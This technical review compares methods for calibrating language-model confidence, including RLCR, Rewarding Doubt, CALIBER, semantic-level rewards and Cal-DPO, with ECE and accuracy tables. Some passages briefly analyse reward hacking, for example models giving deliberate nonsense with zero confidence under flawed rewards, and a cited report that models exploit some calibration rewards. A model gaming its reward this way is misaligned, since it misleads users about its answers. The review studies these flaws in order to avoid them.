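A temperature that works on one kind of question can be wrong for another. When Jin and colleagues fitted the Tülu model's temperature on Alpaca's general instructions, they got 0.53 instead of 2.18. A temperature below 1 sharpens probabilities, so it made an already overconfident model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

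Their alternative also changes the model's weights. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and a constant to add to its logit, then trains on two levels. The lower level adjusts the weights with cross-entropy to predict the training answers. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and constants to spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on separate inputs, while keeping the weights close to their best for the lower level. Without that constraint, the model would give every option the same probability.

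The upper level needs no labels, but it also doesn't measure calibration. Jin and colleagues reason that as an overconfident model becomes less sure, it may pass through a point where its confidence matches its accuracy. To find that point, they try several learning rates and, among the models that keep more than 80% of the original accuracy, choose the one with the lowest ECE. The ECEs they list for this choice match their final results, so they appear to have chosen the settings on the test questions.

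In the main test, they trained on Alpaca and measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. The first four columns of numbers are ECEs.

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Bilevel method | Accuracy, original to bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% to 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% to 45.0% |
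| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% to 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% to 51.6% |

The bilevel method reduced ECE in all four models, although Mistral's accuracy fell by 8 points. Over three training runs, ECE varied widely for Tülu 3 (mean 0.110, standard deviation 0.085) and Mistral (mean 0.149, standard deviation 0.121), but hardly varied for Vicuna and OLMo 2. When Jin and colleagues trained on labelled multiple-choice questions, simple temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than the bilevel method in every model.

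They also trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, measuring semantic confidence from 20 sampled answers per question. The average ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Nearly all of the gain came from Vicuna and Mistral, and with only 300 test questions, the differences in the other two models are too small to interpret. This is the best evidence that a repair of this kind can improve calibration on new questions with free-form answers, although the answers were short facts rather than conversation.

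### Why honest confidence earns the most

Other researchers reward good calibration during reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and give it the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

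$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 50% or 90% gives 0.45, and stating 100% gives 0.40. Ordinary RLVR gives an average of 0.70 whatever confidence the model states.

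With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, which also favours the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. This preference depends on the first term of the reward. Under the squared error alone, an answer with a 70% chance and honest confidence would earn −0.21, but deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

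Only some proper losses can replace the squared error. With the log score used in some other methods, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would average at most $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so nonsense would again get a higher reward. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with bounded proper scores, but the log score is unbounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and reports that models exploit some of them on practical datasets.

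Training may not reach the optimum even when the reward is sound. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values that a model already samples. If a model always outputs 95%, lower values are never rewarded. The same paper describes these methods as typically using GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, that division made models overconfident even under a proper score.

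### RLCR and Rewarding Doubt

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with RLVR alone and with RLVR plus a second model trained to predict whether each answer was right. The other six datasets cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

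| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 1, so the model must have stated a confidence of about 100% every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On the other datasets it roughly halved ECE, to 0.21, which is still high. The model's confidence on those datasets was also inconsistent, since the probabilities it stated for different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

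The base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated before training, with an ECE of 0.53, so RLCR had no good calibration to preserve. The base model's token or semantic confidence may have been much better calibrated, but Damani and colleagues do not report either. On HotpotQA, the ECE of stated confidence fell under RLVR as accuracy rose. RLVR worsened the calibration of stated confidence only on the other datasets.

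RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, which could account for some of the gain. On HotpotQA, however, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis, while the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.34 with it, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. After training on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on similar problems and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

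*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but removes the incentive to answer wrongly. The model writes its answer, which is then fixed, and PPO trains only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On the same test, the two PPO variants from Leng and colleagues, which link confidence to judges' preferences instead of correct answers, had ECEs above 0.32.

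The model seems to have had much of this information before training. A small classifier using the model's internal activations reached an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. Training taught the model to reflect that information in its stated confidence.

How well the training transferred depended on the subject. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639. The model's confidence scores had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were still too high or too low on average. Accuracy did not fall on either test. Some other models still had larger calibration errors than this one after training. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.533 to 0.148 for the 3-billion-parameter version.

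Neither study tested open-ended conversation. Both need an automatic check of each answer, and most requests for advice or explanation don't have one.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that reasons at length to state its confidence both before it starts and after it finishes. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve such a problem, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has reached. The model writes several solutions to each problem. The reward compares the first confidence with the share of those solutions that are correct, and the second with whether that one solution is correct. If 6 of 10 solutions are correct, the target for the first confidence is 0.6 for all ten, while the target for the second is 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one. Both comparisons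 use squared error, and a correct answer earns a further reward.

This design addresses one of the problems with GRPO by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, but Finlay and colleagues encountered another. If a model states nearly the same initial confidence in every attempt at a problem, the reward for that confidence hardly varies within the group, and the other rewards outweigh it. They therefore trained only the initial confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and for the first 100 in the larger one.

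They trained two Cohere models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and compared the results with those of RLVR and a version of RLCR under the same conditions. The table uses the confidence stated after reasoning. The last three columns show ECE on subjects not in the training data.

| Model and training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
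| 7B, RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, before | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, RLVR | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in every column, and its accuracy stayed within 2 points of RLVR's on all four tests. RLCR was sometimes less accurate than RLVR. On GPQA, for example, the larger model scored 42.8% after RLCR and 59.9% after RLVR. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint on the same mathematics questions that they report, which somewhat inflates all the in-domain results but not those on the other three tests.

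Transfer was weakest on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The models answered only about 5% of them correctly, and the 7B model's ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence of around 35%. On GPQA, the same model had a low ECE of 0.093 but an AUROC of only 0.585, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In another variant, the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, probably because it gave almost the same confidence every time.

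Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the choice matters. On mathematics, the 7B model did about equally well either way. On the other three subjects, swapping raised ECE in both models, by as much as 0.23. This is good evidence that the form of the calibration reward affects how well the gain transfers, although all the tests had short, checkable answers. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

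### Rewarding agreement among answers

Stated confidence can vary from one response to the next even when the answer is the same. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, therefore train semantic confidence directly and never ask the model for a number. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and a judge decides which of them are correct and which mean the same thing. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, equal to the share that disagree with it. (A weight on the bonus rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.)

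Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three repeat the same mistake and one is wrong in a different way. With a weight of 1, each right answer gets $1 + 3/7 = 1.43$, each of the three repeated mistakes gets $5/7 = 0.71$, and the lone mistake gets 1. Training should make right answers more common and wrong ones more varied. This addresses the problem Huang and colleagues found in tuned models, which often gave the same false name in every sample.

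The bonus is not a proper scoring rule, so it has no theoretical guarantee of calibration. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected bonus is highest when all the other answers agree with it, rather than when 70% do. The bonus also fails without the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues trained on the bonus alone, accuracy fell to about 3%, because scattered wrong answers received almost the full bonus.

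The models were instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs. ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.26–0.31 to 0.10–0.12. The table gives averages, calculated from the reported results, over three datasets not used in training. The Rewarding Doubt and RLCR rows use stated confidence, and the other rows use semantic confidence.

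| Training | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Qwen: ECE | AUROC | Mistral: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.762 | 0.244 | 0.770 | 0.182 | 0.733 |
| RLVR | 0.162 | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.764 | 0.190 | 0.732 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.204 | 0.759 | 0.109 | 0.738 | 0.145 | 0.768 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.706 | 0.187 | 0.686 | 0.174 | 0.677 |
| Semantic reward | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.109 | 0.848 | 0.141 | 0.783 |

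The semantic reward improved both ECE and AUROC in all three models, but for Llama and Mistral, ECE fell much less on new datasets than on HotpotQA. Rewarding Doubt matched the semantic reward on ECE for Qwen and nearly matched it for Mistral. The semantic reward had a clearer advantage in AUROC. Its accuracy, averaged over all four datasets, was within 2 points of RLVR's for each model.

The comparison with stated confidence is uneven because semantic confidence uses 16 sampled answers per question and stated confidence uses one. Semantic confidence also requires 120 judgements per question of whether two answers agree, although Yu and colleagues found that using a simple measure of word overlap instead preserved most of the gain. The improvement also appeared with four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples. The trained models had better average ECE and AUROC than both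 the original and RLVR models in 23 of 24 of these comparisons.

These runs also test whether the earlier methods work when other researchers use them. Damani and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.03 for RLCR on HotpotQA, but Yu and colleagues got between 0.18 and 0.24 with different starting models that had no paragraphs to read. Finlay and colleagues got 0.092 and 0.029 on mathematics. Evidently, calibration error can vary considerably in practice even when the reward has a good theoretical optimum.

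Like the others, this study used only questions with short answers. Extending it to conversation would require a judge to determine whether two long answers agree and a way to decide whether each is right.

### Calibrated rewards in Cal-DPO

Some preference losses are "calibrated" in a different sense. *Cal-DPO* tries to stop DPO from making chosen answers less probable. It adds two squared errors to a version of the DPO loss:

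$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r_\theta(x,y_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

$r_\theta$ is DPO's log-ratio and $\Delta$ is its margin. The new terms pull the chosen answer's log-ratio toward $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected answer's toward $-1/(2\beta)$, which puts the implicit rewards on the same scale as the assumed true rewards of ½ and −½. "Calibrated" here refers to this match in scale, which the paper distinguishes from matching confidence to accuracy.

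The two kinds of calibration can conflict. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target for a chosen answer is 5, which makes the answer 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gives a false one-word answer a probability of 0.5% and the judge prefers it, reaching the target would raise that probability to 74%, leaving the implicit reward perfectly calibrated but the model confidently wrong.

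Cal-DPO did improve accuracy. The Zephyr SFT model scored 28.1% on GSM8K before preference training, 21.8% after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 34.9% after Cal-DPO on the same data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 27.6% before training, 26.7% after DPO, and 28.4% after Cal-DPO. The paper also tests dialogue, but there a judge compared the quality of replies, and nobody measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

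Cal-DPO could still affect calibration indirectly, because its finite targets may limit the growth of DPO's margin much as IPO does. This is only a prediction without a measurement of ECE or AUROC. Of the preference losses tested, capped-margin DPO comes closest to preserving calibration, but its main trial began with a model that was already overconfident.
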